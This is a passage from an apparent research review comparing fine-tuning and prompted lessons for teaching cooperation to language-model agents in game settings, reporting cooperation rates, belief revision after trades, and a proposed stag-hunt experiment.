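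Madmoun and Lahlou leave open whether fine-tuning would teach cooperation more reliably than lessons in a prompt. Hsing and colleagues' results with seed agents suggest that it can, at least for smaller models. Teams made up only of seed agents cooperated 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for teams fine-tuned on general reasoning problems, so the content of the examples mattered more than the fine-tuning itself. Agents given only cooperative prompts influenced their teammates less than seed agents did, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did better than a seed agent.

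Hsing and colleagues also found something like learned pessimism among agents that had received no outside lessons. In their trading simulation, neutral agents revised their own written beliefs after each encounter. Those that completed five trades or fewer lowered their rating of cooperation by 1 point on a five-point scale, while those that completed more than 20 raised it by 0.75. The groups were small (19 and 12 agents), and agents may have completed fewer trades because they valued cooperation less.

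Fine-tuning on examples of helping had uneven effects in Malenfant's game. It raised SmolLM3-3B's success rate from 0.9 to 64.7 per cent. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-0.6B paid for information in 74.5 per cent of cases but hardly ever went on to succeed, and the much larger Qwen3.6-27B did not improve.

Each of these fine-tuning experiments drew its examples from a single game, as did Liu and colleagues' forward-looking examples. The results show that cooperative habits can carry over from one game to another, but not whether the order of several games matters. Researchers could test this directly by replacing the two prisoner's dilemmas in Madmoun and Lahlou's curriculum with stag hunts. They would fine-tune one set of agents on the games, give another set written lessons, and record contributions and punishment separately in the final game.
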